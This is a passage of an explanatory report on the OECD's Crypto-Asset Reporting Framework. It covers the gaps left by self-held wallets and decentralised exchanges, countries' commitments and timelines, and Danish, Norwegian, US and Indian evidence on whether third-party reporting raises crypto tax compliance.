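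Three industry groups sued almost immediately. They argued that the Treasury had gone beyond what Congress allowed, because a website operator doesn't carry out the trade when the user signs the instruction and the smart contract executes it. They also warned that operators would have to collect personal data they had never needed and that developers would move abroad. Mike Carey, the Republican who sponsored the repeal in the House of Representatives, said the extra filings would overwhelm the IRS.

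Defenders of the rule, such as the Democrat Lloyd Doggett, replied that repeal would create a loophole for wealthy tax cheats and criminals. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that repeal would reduce revenue by about $3.9 billion over ten years.

The industry's legal argument was serious, but no court ruled on it before Congress acted. The worry about filings was weaker, since the IRS already handles reports on far more than 2.6 million investors. The House voted for repeal by 292 to 132 and the Senate by 70 to 28, with many Democrats in favour. President Trump signed the repeal on 10 April 2025.

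The rule never took effect, so we have no evidence of how well it would have worked. Congress overturned it under a law that also bars the Treasury from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. The rules for exchanges that hold customers' assets remained in place. In July 2025 a White House working group recommended that the United States adopt CARF, but without new reporting duties for decentralised finance. If the government follows that advice, American websites for decentralised trading will stay outside the system even if other countries apply the control test.

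### Crypto that leaves an exchange and comes back

Self-held wallets create a reporting gap even for people who start and finish on an ordinary exchange. Marta, from the earlier example, moved 10 ether to a self-held wallet. The ether had cost her €30,000 and was worth the same when she withdrew it. Her exchange reported the withdrawal.

Suppose that six months later, when the ether is worth €40,000, she swaps it on a decentralised exchange for a newer token. Her country taxes gains on swaps, so she has a taxable gain of €10,000. If nobody controls that exchange, the swap goes unreported. The following year she sends the tokens to a second ordinary exchange and sells them at once for €55,000, a further gain of €15,000.

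The second exchange reports that Marta received tokens worth €55,000 and sold them for the same amount. Her tax authority knows that €30,000 of ether left one exchange and €55,000 of another token arrived at a different one. It might suspect a swap in between, but she could also have bought the tokens with other money or received them as payment for work. Even if the authority guesses correctly, it can't divide the €25,000 between the two tax years without knowing when she made the swap and at what value.

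The tax authority therefore has its best chance of noticing the unreported trade when Marta moves the tokens back to an exchange. There is no second report if she keeps them in her wallet, sells them to someone for cash, or spends them at a shop that accepts crypto directly into its own wallet. The FATF expects that people may have less need to convert crypto into ordinary currency as payment systems develop. Exchanges would then see less of what people do with it.

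People who never use an exchange don't appear in the reports. For example, a freelancer could receive stablecoins from a foreign client in a self-held wallet and pay the rent with them.

### How much activity CARF misses

In August 2026 Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain-tracing software, estimated that there was at least $457 billion of potentially taxable activity on blockchains in 2025. According to The Block's *Chainalysis says global crypto taxable activity topped $457 billion in 2025* (2026), CARF covers only 14% of this activity. That is about $64 billion. The remaining $393 billion includes trading on decentralised exchanges, transfers between individuals, payments, and income earned on the blockchain.

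Chainalysis examined the public records of six blockchains: Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana, Tron, BNB Smart Chain and Base. It added together gains, payments in crypto, and income from mining, staking, lending and gambling. The United States had the largest national total, at $112.6 billion, and the EU as a whole had $125.1 billion.

CARF covers more than 14% of all crypto activity, because that figure leaves out trades inside centralised exchanges, which CARF covers best. Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Crypto Trading and Transfers Reached $457B+ in Past Year* explains that these trades never appear on public ledgers, which is why Chainalysis left them out. If, purely for illustration, they produced another $457 billion of taxable activity, all of it reportable, CARF's share of the total would be 57%. The real share could be higher or lower, because the estimate doesn't measure taxable activity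 inside exchanges.

The $457 billion isn't an estimate of taxable profit either. If someone buys bitcoin for $900 and later spends it on a $1,000 laptop, the gain is $100, but a total that includes payments probably counts the full $1,000. Countries also tax different things, and some don't tax private gains. The national figures are less certain than the total because a ledger doesn't show where people live. The FATF notes that estimates of regional activity usually rely on indirect signs, such as which platforms people use.

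The 14% also depends on how countries apply the control test. Chainalysis counted decentralised exchanges as outside CARF, but some have a company in charge and would have to report if countries enforced the test. The figure is for 2025, before reporting under CARF began.

Chainalysis has a commercial interest in these results, since a tax authority that believes most activity escapes CARF has more reason to buy tracing tools. The estimate still supports the modest claim that a lot of potentially taxable activity takes place where no exchange reports it.

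### Tracing and taxpayer declarations

Tax authorities can cover part of the gap by tracing transactions on the blockchain. Tracing companies label addresses they recognise, such as those of exchanges, and group others that seem to belong to the same person. If Marta's tax authority knew her wallet address, an official could find the swap on the blockchain and work out both of her gains.

CARF makes tracing easier because the tax authority can request a customer's wallet address from the exchange's records, instead of relying on a software company's guess about which wallet is theirs. It can do this only for people it already has a reason to ask about.

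Tracing is less reliable when people try to hide their transactions. A mixer combines crypto from many users so that outsiders can't easily tell whose is whose, and a bridge lets people move crypto to another blockchain. Some smart contracts also hide amounts and addresses. Most taxpayers probably don't use these tools, but those with the most to hide might.

Governments can also ask taxpayers directly. Thomson Reuters suggests that some countries may require people to declare their crypto holdings and income if more activity moves away from exchanges. In 2019 Brazil began requiring residents to report crypto transactions made without a Brazilian exchange when those transactions exceeded 30,000 reais in a month. The US income tax return asks every taxpayer whether they received or disposed of digital assets during the year.

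Declarations can cover wallets and platforms that CARF can't, but they lack the main advantage of third-party reporting, because the information comes from the person who owes the tax. They work better when the tax authority can check at least part of the answer. For example, if it asks Marta for the address of the wallet that received her €30,000 of ether, it can compare her answer with the address her exchange has on file.

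## From political commitment to the first exchange of data

By October 2026, 77 jurisdictions had committed to CARF. Far fewer will exchange data in 2027, because a government can commit years before passing a law, and can pass a law before it has any partner to exchange data with.

### Commitment, law and exchange relationship

News reports use the word "implementation" for three different things:

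- a political commitment, which is a government's promise to start exchanging data by a certain year;
- a domestic law that makes reporting providers collect the data and report it to the tax authority;
- an exchange relationship, which is an agreement in effect between two particular countries to send each other the data.

A political commitment alone creates no duties for crypto exchanges. Without a law, a country's exchanges don't have to ask customers where they are resident for tax, so its tax authority has nothing to send abroad. If the country has a law but no exchange relationship with France, its tax authority may hold a report on Claire, the French resident from the earlier examples, but can't send it there.

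The law and the exchange relationship provide the legal basis for exchanging data, but the political commitment usually comes first and limits what a government can later refuse. In *The Global Forum's CARF Commitment Process*, Manatta (2024) writes that a government that commits is expected to exchange data with every interested country that has implemented CARF and keeps data secure. The EU is an exception to this order. Hungary was not on the OECD's list of committed jurisdictions in June 2025, although DAC8 already obliged it to apply the rules from 2026.

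Governments often announce that they have "joined" CARF when they sign the multilateral exchange agreement, but no data flows until two countries have both confirmed their laws and listed each other. Under the text in States of Jersey's *Jersey's signature of the new Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement (MCAA)* (2025), the agreement takes effect between them on the day when the second one notifies the OECD. If all 48 jurisdictions due to start in 2027 listed each other, they would form 1,128 pairs, and each pair needs both sides to act. (EU members can exchange with each other under DAC8.)

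Forty-eight jurisdictions signed the agreement at a ceremony in Paraguay in November 2024. A year later the total was 53, according to *Global Crypto Reporting Framework Statistics for 2026* (Avinash D., 2026), a compilation by a crypto tax software company. RegFollower reports that Montenegro, Oman, Panama, Peru, Rwanda and Uruguay signed in December 2025.

Jersey can't use the multilateral convention to exchange data with the UK, Guernsey or the Isle of Man, presumably because the islands take part in it through the UK. It therefore planned to conclude separate agreements with each of them before the first deadline in September 2027.

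### How the Global Forum chooses and recruits countries

In November 2022 the leaders of the G20 asked the Global Forum to get "relevant jurisdictions" to adopt CARF. In September 2023 they asked it for a common timetable. The Global Forum set up a working group open to all its members, and 50 had joined by July 2024, according to the OECD's *Bringing Tax Transparency to Crypto-Assets* (2024).

A jurisdiction is relevant if it hosts a significant number of crypto businesses that would have to report. If such a jurisdiction stays out of the framework, exchanges can move there and customers can follow. Relevance doesn't depend on how many residents own crypto. Pakistan, for example, ranks in the top four countries for crypto adoption, according to a Chainalysis ranking cited by the news site CoinGeek, but it wasn't among the relevant jurisdictions that the OECD listed as uncommitted in June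 2025.

Finding the relevant jurisdictions is harder than it was for the CRS. Banks need licences nearly everywhere and rarely move, but many countries had little regulation of crypto exchanges, which can relocate within months. The Global Forum's group coordinated with the FATF, which had been identifying countries that host important crypto businesses.

The Global Forum then wrote to governments. In August 2024 its chair told Estonia's finance minister that Estonia was "very likely" to host a relevant crypto sector. If further discussions with Estonian officials confirmed this, the Global Forum would expect Estonia to commit by the Forum's plenary meeting that November. The chair asked for an answer by 31 October. Estonia could commit by replying to the letter, and an official could send the reply because Estonia had already announced that it intended to exchange data from 2027. The standard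 date for first exchanges was 2027, but a country with "particular challenges" could choose 2028.

The Global Forum seems to have set a low bar for relevance. It identified Jersey as relevant in 2024, although the island's government thought no more than twenty businesses there would fall under the rules. A low bar is sensible if the aim is to stop exchanges from moving, since a place with few exchanges today could attract many more by staying out of the framework.

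The Global Forum continues to look for new crypto centres and identified 12 more relevant jurisdictions in 2025, according to Avinash D. It also helps governments prepare, and more than 50 had asked for its model legislation by late 2025. Countries that host no significant crypto businesses can also commit, so that their tax authorities can receive data on residents who trade abroad. Of the 76 jurisdictions committed by early 2026, 20 were developing countries, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity-building programme reaches new heights in 2025*.

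### What pressure the Global Forum can apply

The Global Forum relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on governments, because it can't fine them or order them to pass laws. It names relevant jurisdictions that haven't committed, tracks the progress of those that have, and reports to the G20. Under the CRS, it also reviews each country's law and practice and publishes a rating.

Concern for its reputation can be enough to make a small financial centre adopt the framework. Jersey's government told its parliament that failing to adopt international standards could do "potentially severe" harm to the island's reputation. Foreign banks may become more cautious about doing business with a place that has a bad reputation, and other governments may blacklist it. The EU already considers whether countries apply the CRS when it draws up its list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions.

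Countries in the exchange agreement can also put pressure on each other. If one tax authority finds that another has seriously failed to comply, for instance by sending late or inadequate data, it can suspend exchanges immediately. Suspension hurts a country that wants data on its own residents, but it is a weak threat against a place with no income tax.

Large countries have less to fear from this, because few banks would stop dealing with India or the United States over an OECD report. The commitment process has worked best with small centres such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey, which is useful because exchanges can easily set up there. It has had less success with large countries that move at their own pace.

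### How the number of commitments grew

The usual figures, which rise from 48 jurisdictions in 2023 to 77 in 2026, are not directly comparable, because the earliest ones are based on something weaker than a formal commitment.

| Date | Jurisdictions | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2023 | 48 | Signatories of a joint statement of intent |
| July 2024 | 58 | Signatories of the same statement |
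| 26 November 2024 | 61 | Formal commitments to start by 2027 or 2028 |
| 17 June 2025 | 69 | Formal commitments |
| 2 December 2025 | 75 | Formal commitments |
| Early 2026 | 76 | Formal commitments |
| October 2026 | 77 | Formal commitments |

The UK government's *International Joint Statement on the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2023) introduced a joint statement in which governments said they intended to bring in CARF in time to exchange data by 2027. The number of signatories grew to 59. A formal commitment process then replaced the statement, and within two years 11 of the 59 had either delayed their plans or not yet confirmed them. Comparing the signatories with the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2025) shows that eight had made no formal commitment by June 2025: Argentina, Armenia, Australia, Belize, Chile, Hungary, Mauritius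 and Monaco. Barbados, Singapore and the United States had committed, but only for 2028.

The number of jurisdictions due to start in 2027 fell during 2025, even as the total rose. The OECD's June list had 52 in that group. *Bringing transparency to crypto assets*, an article in the accountancy magazine AB, cited 50 from the OECD's November update. By early December the figure was 48, which Vixio's *Crypto Firms in 48 Jurisdictions Face New Tax Reporting Rules* used in January 2026. The drop of four is a net change, so more than four jurisdictions may have left the group if others joined it.

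Canada, Mexico and Switzerland are the largest economies that moved their first exchange from 2027 to 2028. The main reason for such delays is that data exchanged in 2027 covers trades made in 2026, so a country needed its rules to apply from 1 January 2026. Canada had published a draft law in August 2025, but its parliament had not passed it by the start of 2026. Switzerland had a law but no approved partners for exchanging data.

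Three different groups can be confused because each has 48 members: the original signatories of the joint statement, the countries that signed the exchange agreement in Paraguay, and the countries due to exchange data in 2027. The United States, for instance, signed the joint statement but won't exchange data in 2027.

### Where countries stood in December 2026

In the 48 jurisdictions in the first group, providers were due to start collecting data on 1 January 2026. The group includes the UK, Japan, Brazil, South Korea and nearly all of the EU. British exchanges will send their first reports to HMRC in 2027. Jersey expected to set a deadline of 30 June 2027 for its providers, which would give its tax authority three months to sort the data and send it abroad.

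The second group was still passing laws in late 2026. Hong Kong's legislature approved its law on 4 November, less than two months before providers have to start collecting data on 1 January 2027. *香港立法會通過CARF加密資產稅務申報法案 2027年起服務商須蒸集用戶資料* (2026), from the Chinese-language news outlet 品傳媒, reports that Hong Kong will exchange the data from 2028. The amended CRS will also take effect there in 2028, and exchanges under it will begin in 2029. The tax department has set up a team to answer providers' questions. Christopher Hui, the city's financial services secretary, justified the law mainly by citing Hong Kong's reputation as a financial centre, much as Jersey's government had done.

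The United Arab Emirates has the same CARF dates as Hong Kong, according to Digital Watch's *UAE commits to global crypto tax transparency*. The UAE's commitment matters because Dubai has spent years attracting crypto exchanges, including Binance.

Australia is further behind. It signed the joint statement but was still on the OECD's list of uncommitted jurisdictions in June 2025. The government announced its plan in a budget update at the end of that year and published a draft law on 15 October 2026, with only two weeks for comments, according to the Australian Treasury's *Crypto asset tax transparency* (2026). The draft would also make exchanges report Australian residents' transactions to the national tax office, which would help domestic enforcement even before other countries send data. To exchange data in 2028, Australia would need its rules to cover 2027, which left parliament very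 little time to pass them.

Switzerland shows that a country can have CARF rules in law and still be unable to exchange data. Its rules became law on 1 January 2026, but the government decided in November 2025 not to apply them yet because a parliamentary committee had suspended its work on choosing partner countries. The government originally proposed 74 partners, but on 25 November 2026 it approved a list of 57, including the UK and every EU member (Faridi, 2026, *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting*). Data exchange will start in 2028, and only with listed countries that express interest and meet the OECD's standards.

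Seventy-six other jurisdictions have committed to CARF, so at least 19 of them are missing from the Swiss list. Their absence doesn't necessarily break Switzerland's commitment, because some may have no law yet or inadequate data protection. But if a resident of one of these jurisdictions trades on a Swiss exchange, Switzerland won't report them to their home country until it adds that country to the list.

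| Jurisdiction | Status of the law | First year of trades covered | First exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | In force | 2026 | 2027 |
| Hong Kong | Passed in November 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Switzerland | Passed, with application postponed | 2027 | 2028 |
| Australia | Draft published in October 2026 | 2027, if it keeps to a 2028 exchange | 2028 at the earliest |
| United States | Treasury regulations needed | 2028 | 2029 |

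### The United States

The OECD's *Global Forum celebrates 15 years of progress and extends tax transparency* (2024) already included the United States among the jurisdictions committed to CARF, so CoinGeek was wrong to describe it as one of the countries that had not signed up. The US target for first exchanging data has moved from 2027 in the joint statement to 2028 in the June 2025 list, and is now 2029.

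American exchanges already report to the IRS on Form 1099-DA, which can cause confusion about CARF. The form covers sales since 1 January 2025, and customers received the first copies in early 2026. It can contain more detail than a CARF report. Exchanges generally list individual sales with their dates and proceeds, and for assets that customers bought from 2026 onwards and kept in the same account, they must also report what the customer paid. With that figure, a tax authority can calculate the gain, which it often can't do from CARF's yearly totals.

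However, the form is for American taxpayers, and an exchange doesn't have to file one for a customer who has shown that they are a foreigner living abroad. If Claire trades on a platform run from the United States, the IRS gets no 1099-DA about her and has nothing to send to France. The IRS also learns little from the form about Americans who trade on foreign exchanges. The US repealed its reporting rule for decentralised platforms in 2025, but this didn't affect either problem.

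For the United States to take part in CARF, the Treasury has to issue regulations that make American providers identify and report foreign customers. In November 2025 it sent a proposed rule to the White House for review. After that review, the Treasury must publish the proposal, consider comments and issue a final rule. Providers then need time to change their systems. For an exchange of data in 2029, the final rule would have to cover trades from the start of 2028.

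The United States has a good reason to follow through on its commitment to CARF. Cooper (2025), in *67 Jurisdictions Commit to Implement the Crypto Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)*, found the commitment surprising because the country has never joined the CRS, but pointed out that the IRS would receive data on Americans who use foreign exchanges. The United States had less need for the CRS because its own Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) already forced foreign banks to report their American customers. FATCA doesn't cover crypto exchanges in the same way, because many of them don't count as financial institutions.

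The United States has a less encouraging record on reciprocity. The OECD's *Automatic Exchange of Information (AEOI)* (2025) notes that it has exchanged data under FATCA since 2015 and promised many partners that it would work towards sending them as much as it receives. It still sends much less, and generally doesn't report foreigners' account balances, for example. A government that wanted data on its own taxpayers without burdening American exchanges might try to treat CARF the same way, although CARF partners could refuse to send data to a country that sends them none in return.

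The American delay affects other countries less than the size of the American market suggests, because large American exchanges often serve foreigners through local companies. Coinbase, for instance, has a company in Luxembourg with an EU licence, so its EU customers' trades are reportable there. The people most likely to go unreported are foreigners who hold accounts directly with an American company, and those in countries where the exchange has no local company that must report.

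### Relevant countries that have not committed

In June 2025 the OECD listed six relevant jurisdictions without a formal commitment: Argentina, Australia, El Salvador, India, Panama and Vietnam. It noted that India and Panama were preparing to commit. Australia has since drafted its law, and Panama has signed the exchange agreement. The number of committed jurisdictions has risen only from 75 to 77 since December 2025, so at most two of the other four can have committed in that time, unless another country withdrew.

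The problem differs among these four countries. India and Vietnam have huge numbers of crypto users, and their own tax authorities lose most while the two countries stay out, because they receive no data on residents who trade abroad. El Salvador has a small population, but it made bitcoin legal tender in 2021 and has tried to attract crypto companies ever since. An exchange based there could serve customers from many countries without reporting them, so other governments lose more from El Salvador's absence than its own government does.

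### Slower than the Common Reporting Standard

The OECD published the full text of the CRS in July 2014, and the first countries exchanged data a little over three years later, in September 2017. For CARF, the same steps will take almost five years, from October 2022 to September 2027. The interval is still more than four years if counted from June 2023, by which time the OECD had also finished the exchange agreement.

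Countries can reuse much of what they set up for the CRS, including the treaty, the system for sending files and often the website where businesses submit reports. The Global Forum expected this to speed up adoption. But banks had a head start on the CRS in 2014, because FATCA had already required them to identify their American customers. Most crypto exchanges had never reported customers to a foreign tax authority, and many governments were still deciding how to regulate them.

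The two standards have first groups of almost the same size, with 49 jurisdictions for the CRS in 2017 and 48 for CARF in 2027. The CRS then grew faster, as another 51 jurisdictions were due to start in 2018, while CARF had only 27 commitments for later years in December 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to CARF, because almost every country has banks but not every country hosts crypto exchanges.

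The CRS also offers some evidence of how reliable such commitments are. Of the 100 jurisdictions due to start in 2017 or 2018, all but three (Nauru, Niue, and Trinidad and Tobago) had exchanged data by December 2025. Some later commitments have also been delayed. Jordan was due to start in 2023 but, according to the OECD, still lacked parts of the necessary law and agreements. Most governments that have committed to CARF will therefore probably exchange data eventually, but the published dates are less certain, especially for countries that had no law by late 2026.

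### What a one-year delay leaves unreported

France is in the group whose reporting starts with trades made in 2026, while Hong Kong's starts with trades made in 2027. Suppose Claire buys €50,000 of bitcoin on an exchange in Hong Kong and later sells it for €80,000. The data the French tax authority receives depends on when she trades. The table assumes that France has exchange relationships with both Hong Kong and the UK, and that each sends data only for the years it has to.

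| Claire's trades | Report from Hong Kong | Report if the exchange were in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Buys and sells in 2026 | None | Purchase and sale, by September 2027 |
| Buys in 2026, sells in 2027 | Sale only, by September 2028 | Purchase by September 2027, sale by September 2028 |
| Buys and sells in 2027 | Purchase and sale, by September 2028 | Purchase and sale, by September 2028 |

If Claire makes both trades in 2026, her €30,000 gain never appears in a CARF report, because Hong Kong's first file covers only 2027 transactions and doesn't include balances. If she sells in 2027 instead, France learns about the €80,000 but not what she paid.

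The French authority may still find the earlier gain. If Claire keeps trading in 2027, the report will show that she has an account in Hong Kong, and an official can ask her when she opened it and what she did with it. France already requires residents to declare crypto accounts abroad, so officials would have reason to investigate if the account was missing from her tax return. But if she withdraws everything and stops using the exchange before the end of 2026, the first Hong Kong report won't include her.

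Each postponement gives people with undeclared gains another year to sell and leave. To use that time, they need an exchange in a country that starts late, which they can identify from the OECD's list. On a US exchange, they would have until the end of 2027.

A country that delays may lose little tax itself. Hong Kong, for example, doesn't generally tax private investors' capital gains, so it has limited use for data on its residents' trades in France. If Hong Kong starts late, most of the lost tax is owed to other governments. This is one reason the Global Forum has to push countries to keep to a common date.

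## Evidence on whether reporting makes crypto users pay tax

No tax authority has yet received any data under CARF, so all the evidence on how it will affect tax payments is indirect. It comes from domestic reporting rules, from other kinds of income, and from studies of crypto users before reporting began. The case for CARF as a way to collect tax depends on three claims:

- crypto users declare much less than they should;
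- they declare more when someone else reports their trades;
- most of them don't escape the reports by moving to places that nobody reports on.

There is good evidence for the claim about under-declaration. Most of what we know about the other two comes from Denmark.

### How much goes undeclared

Tax returns alone can't show how many people leave crypto off them, so *Crypto Tax Evasion* (Meling, Mogstad and Vestre, 2024) compared Norwegian returns with a representative survey. In the survey, 6.9% of people aged 15 and over held crypto in 2021, but the tax returns of the whole population showed that only 0.8% declared any. This means that 88% of holders broke the rules by not declaring their crypto.

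The survey is the weak point because only a quarter of the people contacted answered it. The true rate of non-declaration is higher than 88% if some respondents hid their crypto, and lower if crypto enthusiasts were more likely to answer. *Who Owns Cryptocurrency?*, another Norwegian study, avoids this problem by matching tax returns with a list of customers of Celsius, a foreign crypto platform. Fewer than half of the Norwegian taxpayers on the list had declared any crypto.

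People who don't declare their crypto may still owe no tax on it. Norway makes everyone declare their crypto because it has a wealth tax, but in 2021 unmarried people paid that tax only on net wealth above 1.5 million kroner (about $150,000). Gains are taxed only when the owner sells. Someone with net wealth of 400,000 kroner, including 50,000 kroner of bitcoin they bought and kept, would break the law by leaving the bitcoin off their return, but they would owe no tax on it. They would probably face no penalty either, because the penalty is a 20% surcharge on the unpaid tax.

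Meling and his co-authors therefore separately estimated that non-declarers owed an average of between $200 and $1,087 in unpaid tax. The lower figure counts only the tax that non-declarers on Norwegian exchanges owed on their activity there. The upper figure is 5% more than the average crypto tax of people who declared. With about 270,000 non-declarers, the national total comes to between $54 million and $295 million, which is not a huge amount even at the upper end.

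Boas and Barake (2024), in *Enforcing Taxes on Cryptocurrencies*, linked every trade on Denmark's three crypto exchanges from 2016 to 2021 to the customers' tax returns. Danish sellers have to declare a gain or a loss, yet more than 90% of them declared neither in every year from 2017 to 2021. The true share who failed to comply is probably higher, because the researchers counted anyone who declared any amount as compliant.

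Denmark lost an estimated 419 million kroner in unpaid crypto tax in 2021, equal to 1.4% of its tax revenue from financial assets. That is about $170 per active crypto investor, slightly below the Norwegian range. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 2,401 customers of Danish exchanges to an estimated 390,000 investors, most of whom traded elsewhere and may have behaved differently.

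The American evidence is harder to interpret. *Who reports cryptocurrency to the IRS?* (Hoopes, Menzer and Wilde, 2025) found some sign of crypto in the tax records of 6.5% of individuals between 2013 and 2021. Surveys and other sources suggest that 12% to 21% of American adults had owned crypto by then. Some of the owners missing from the tax records were evading tax, but others had never sold their crypto and had no gain to report, and the study can't separate the two groups.

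Several governments have published or shared the number of people who declare crypto. Divly, a crypto tax software company, has compared these counts with estimates of ownership.

| Country | People who declared crypto, 2025 | Estimated owners | Share who declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 73,131 | 500,000 | 15% |
| Finland | 18,000 | 450,000 | 4% |
| Sweden | About 9,000 | 320,000 to 740,000 | 1% to 3% |

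Norway's share would be higher even if people were equally honest in all three countries, because Norwegians have to declare crypto they merely hold, while people in Finland and Sweden who only buy and hold normally have no gain to declare. Divly, which sells software to people who need to declare crypto, also estimates that 1.76% of owners worldwide do so. That figure is too speculative to be of much use, because for many countries Divly estimated the number of declarants from internet searches about crypto tax.

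### Whether reports raise declarations

The classic evidence for third-party reporting comes from an experiment on ordinary income. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The working-paper version gives an evasion rate of 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

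Reporting doesn't explain all of this difference. The researchers chose whom to audit at random, but they didn't randomly assign which income had a third-party report. Wages mostly had one and self-employment income mostly didn't, and the two also differ in other ways. For example, a cleaner's cash payments would be easier to hide than a salary under almost any system.

Crypto users have responded much less. Norway's tax authority has ordered the country's exchanges to hand over identifiable trading records since 2019, and it announces each year how many crypto investors it has found. But Meling and colleagues found that 80% of people with crypto from these exchanges didn't declare it in 2021, compared with 91% of people who used only foreign exchanges or the blockchain. The data sharing may not explain this difference, since honest people may prefer a regulated local exchange. The main Norwegian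 exchanges also email their customers about the tax rules and give them free tools for filling in the return, which could also explain some of it.

Boas and Barake have better evidence on cause and effect because they could observe a change in reporting. In January 2019 the Danish tax authority ordered all domestic exchanges to hand over records of their customers' trades from the previous three years. They followed 9,903 people who had used Danish exchanges and 8,088 who had used only foreign ones, whom they identified from bank transfers. The order didn't apply to foreign exchanges, so their customers show roughly what would have happened without it.

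Between the 2017 boom and 2020, the gains declared by customers of foreign exchanges fell by 56%, while those declared by customers of Danish exchanges rose by about 48%. The researchers attribute this difference of 104 percentage points to the order. Their interpretation is supported by the fact that the two groups' declared gains had moved together before it.

The increase is less impressive in money, because these customers had declared so little to begin with. The order added about 10.6 million kroner to the gains they declared in 2020, which Boas and Barake estimate was 26.5% of the gains they actually made. By the same calculation, more than 60% remained undeclared. (They had to estimate the actual gains by assuming that, without the order, people would have gone on declaring 11% of them, as in 2017.)

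Large traders, who have more reason to expect an audit, seem to have responded most. Among the top tenth of sellers, people who declared nothing still made 55% of sales by value in 2021, compared with around 90% among everyone else.

One likely reason reporting did so much less for crypto than for wages is that Denmark and Norway fill in most wages and bank interest on the tax return in advance, but didn't do this for crypto. To cheat on prefilled income, a taxpayer has to change a figure that the authority already has. The Danish authority also couldn't match half of the exchanges' customers to a taxpayer, mainly because the exchanges had not systematically collected taxpayer numbers before 2019.

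CARF fixes the problem of matching reports to taxpayers, since customers normally have to give a taxpayer number. It also requires reports every year, rather than through occasional orders that cover past years. But the reports give only yearly purchase totals, not what a customer paid for the units they sold, so a tax authority often can't fill in the customer's gain for them. CARF will probably improve compliance more than the Danish order did but leave it well below the near-perfect level for wages.

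### Letters and reminders

Tax authorities can use the data more effectively by writing to taxpayers. In November 2020, Norway sent reminder letters to all 1,401 taxpayers who had declared crypto for 2018 but not for 2019. Meling and colleagues found that a letter raised the chance of declaring by 25 percentage points and brought in just enough tax to cover its cost. These people had declared crypto before, so they were probably easier to persuade than most. In the Danish audit experiment, Kleven and colleagues found that letters threatening an audit also led people to declare more, especially when the stated probability of an audit was high.

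The number of Norwegians declaring crypto has since grown from 6,470 for 2019 to about 73,000 for 2024. Officials credit enforcement, education and better online forms, according to Digital Watch's *Norway sees surge in cryptocurrency tax declarations*. Crypto ownership also grew, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Most of the increase came before Norway began routine third-party reporting by crypto businesses in January 2026. A later rise in declarations therefore won't necessarily be due to CARF.

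A question on the tax return may increase crypto reporting a little. The US return has asked about crypto since 2019. Hoopes and colleagues found that people who prepared their own returns then reported more crypto than people who paid a professional, by up to 16% of a very low starting rate, but the difference was statistically significant in only seven of ten random samples.

There is not yet a measured effect on compliance from the first season of the American Form 1099-DA. *Crypto Users Want to Comply, but Knowledge Gaps Persist, Survey Finds* (Shaw) describes a survey of 3,000 American crypto users by Coinbase and the tax software company CoinTracker. About 74% knew that crypto is taxable, but only 49% knew that every sale is a taxable event, and 61% were unaware of the new reporting rules. Reporting can't deter people who don't know about it, so first-year results may understate the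 form's eventual effect.

The survey also suggests that some under-declaration results from confusion rather than evasion. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought that moving crypto between their own wallets was taxable. The two companies have an interest in that conclusion, since one wants its customers left alone and the other sells help with the problem, but the mistakes are believable.

### Whether users move out of reach

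Customers could get around the Danish order by opening an account at a foreign exchange. To find out how many did, Boas and Barake compared 835 people who had used both Danish and foreign exchanges before 2019 with 8,733 who had used only foreign ones. They counted someone as active on a foreign exchange in any quarter when the person made a bank transfer to or from one.

After the order, both groups used foreign exchanges less than their earlier average, which included the 2017 boom. But use fell much less among people who also had Danish accounts, and the difference was clear within two quarters. The researchers conclude that these people moved trades abroad to avoid the reports. They did so sooner than others began to declare, perhaps because people determined to hide something pay closer attention to the rules.

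The estimated shift equals about a third of the group's earlier activity on Danish exchanges. This is probably too high for customers in general, since everyone in the group already had a foreign account and could move easily. If nobody else moved, the shift was 3.7% of all earlier activity on Danish exchanges. The data don't show where the true figure lies between 3.7% and a third. The estimate also leaves out crypto that people sent directly between exchanges without using a bank.

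Other evidence, on licensing rather than tax reporting, shows that crypto trading moves easily between exchanges. *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?* (2026) finds that the EU's licensing law, MiCA, shifted stablecoin trading from some exchanges to others but barely changed the total.

India's 1% tax deduction on crypto sales is a more extreme case. Business Today's *Up to 5 million crypto users shifted to offshore trading platforms* (2023) reports calculations by the Esya Centre, the think tank which estimated that up to five million users moved offshore. The government received 70 million rupees from Indians' trades on offshore platforms, out of 35 billion that it should have collected. At 1%, 35 billion rupees of tax implies 3.5 trillion rupees of offshore trading, about 14 times as much as on Indian exchanges.

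Official figures suggest that some of the users who left may have come back. *India 1% TDS on Crypto Statistics for 2026*, by KoinX, another tax software company, cites finance ministry data showing that declared crypto trading rose from 221 billion rupees in the 2022–23 tax year to 512 billion in 2024–25. But crypto prices rose steeply over those years, the deduction applied for only nine months of 2022–23, and large offshore exchanges such as Binance registered in India in 2024. Declared trading could therefore have more than doubled even if few users chose to return.

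CARF should reduce moves like those Boas and Barake observed, since most of the foreign exchanges that Danes could move to will also have to report. It does less to prevent moves to exchanges in non-participating countries, decentralised exchanges and self-held wallets. Nobody has measured how many people will make these moves. The Danish figures may overstate the number, because opening an account at a second exchange takes minutes, while trading from a self-held wallet takes some skill and users risk losing everything if they lose the key.

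### Official revenue forecasts

Governments expect reporting to raise modest revenue. HMRC said in July 2025 that CARF could raise up to £315 million by April 2030. The European Commission's impact assessment for DAC8 estimated that it would raise €1 billion to €2.4 billion a year. In the United States, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in 2021 that wider reporting by crypto brokers, under the law behind Form 1099-DA, would raise about $28 billion over ten years. The committee's published table doesn't show the assumptions used for that estimate.

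These forecasts equal roughly £1.50 per resident per year in the UK (if the money arrives over three years), €2 to €5 in the EU and $8 in the United States. The Danish estimate of all unpaid crypto tax in 2021 is about $11 per resident. The American forecast therefore looks optimistic, unless Americans' gains are much larger than Danes', while the British one looks cautious. This comparison is rough because 2021 was a boom year and Denmark taxes crypto gains at up to 53%.

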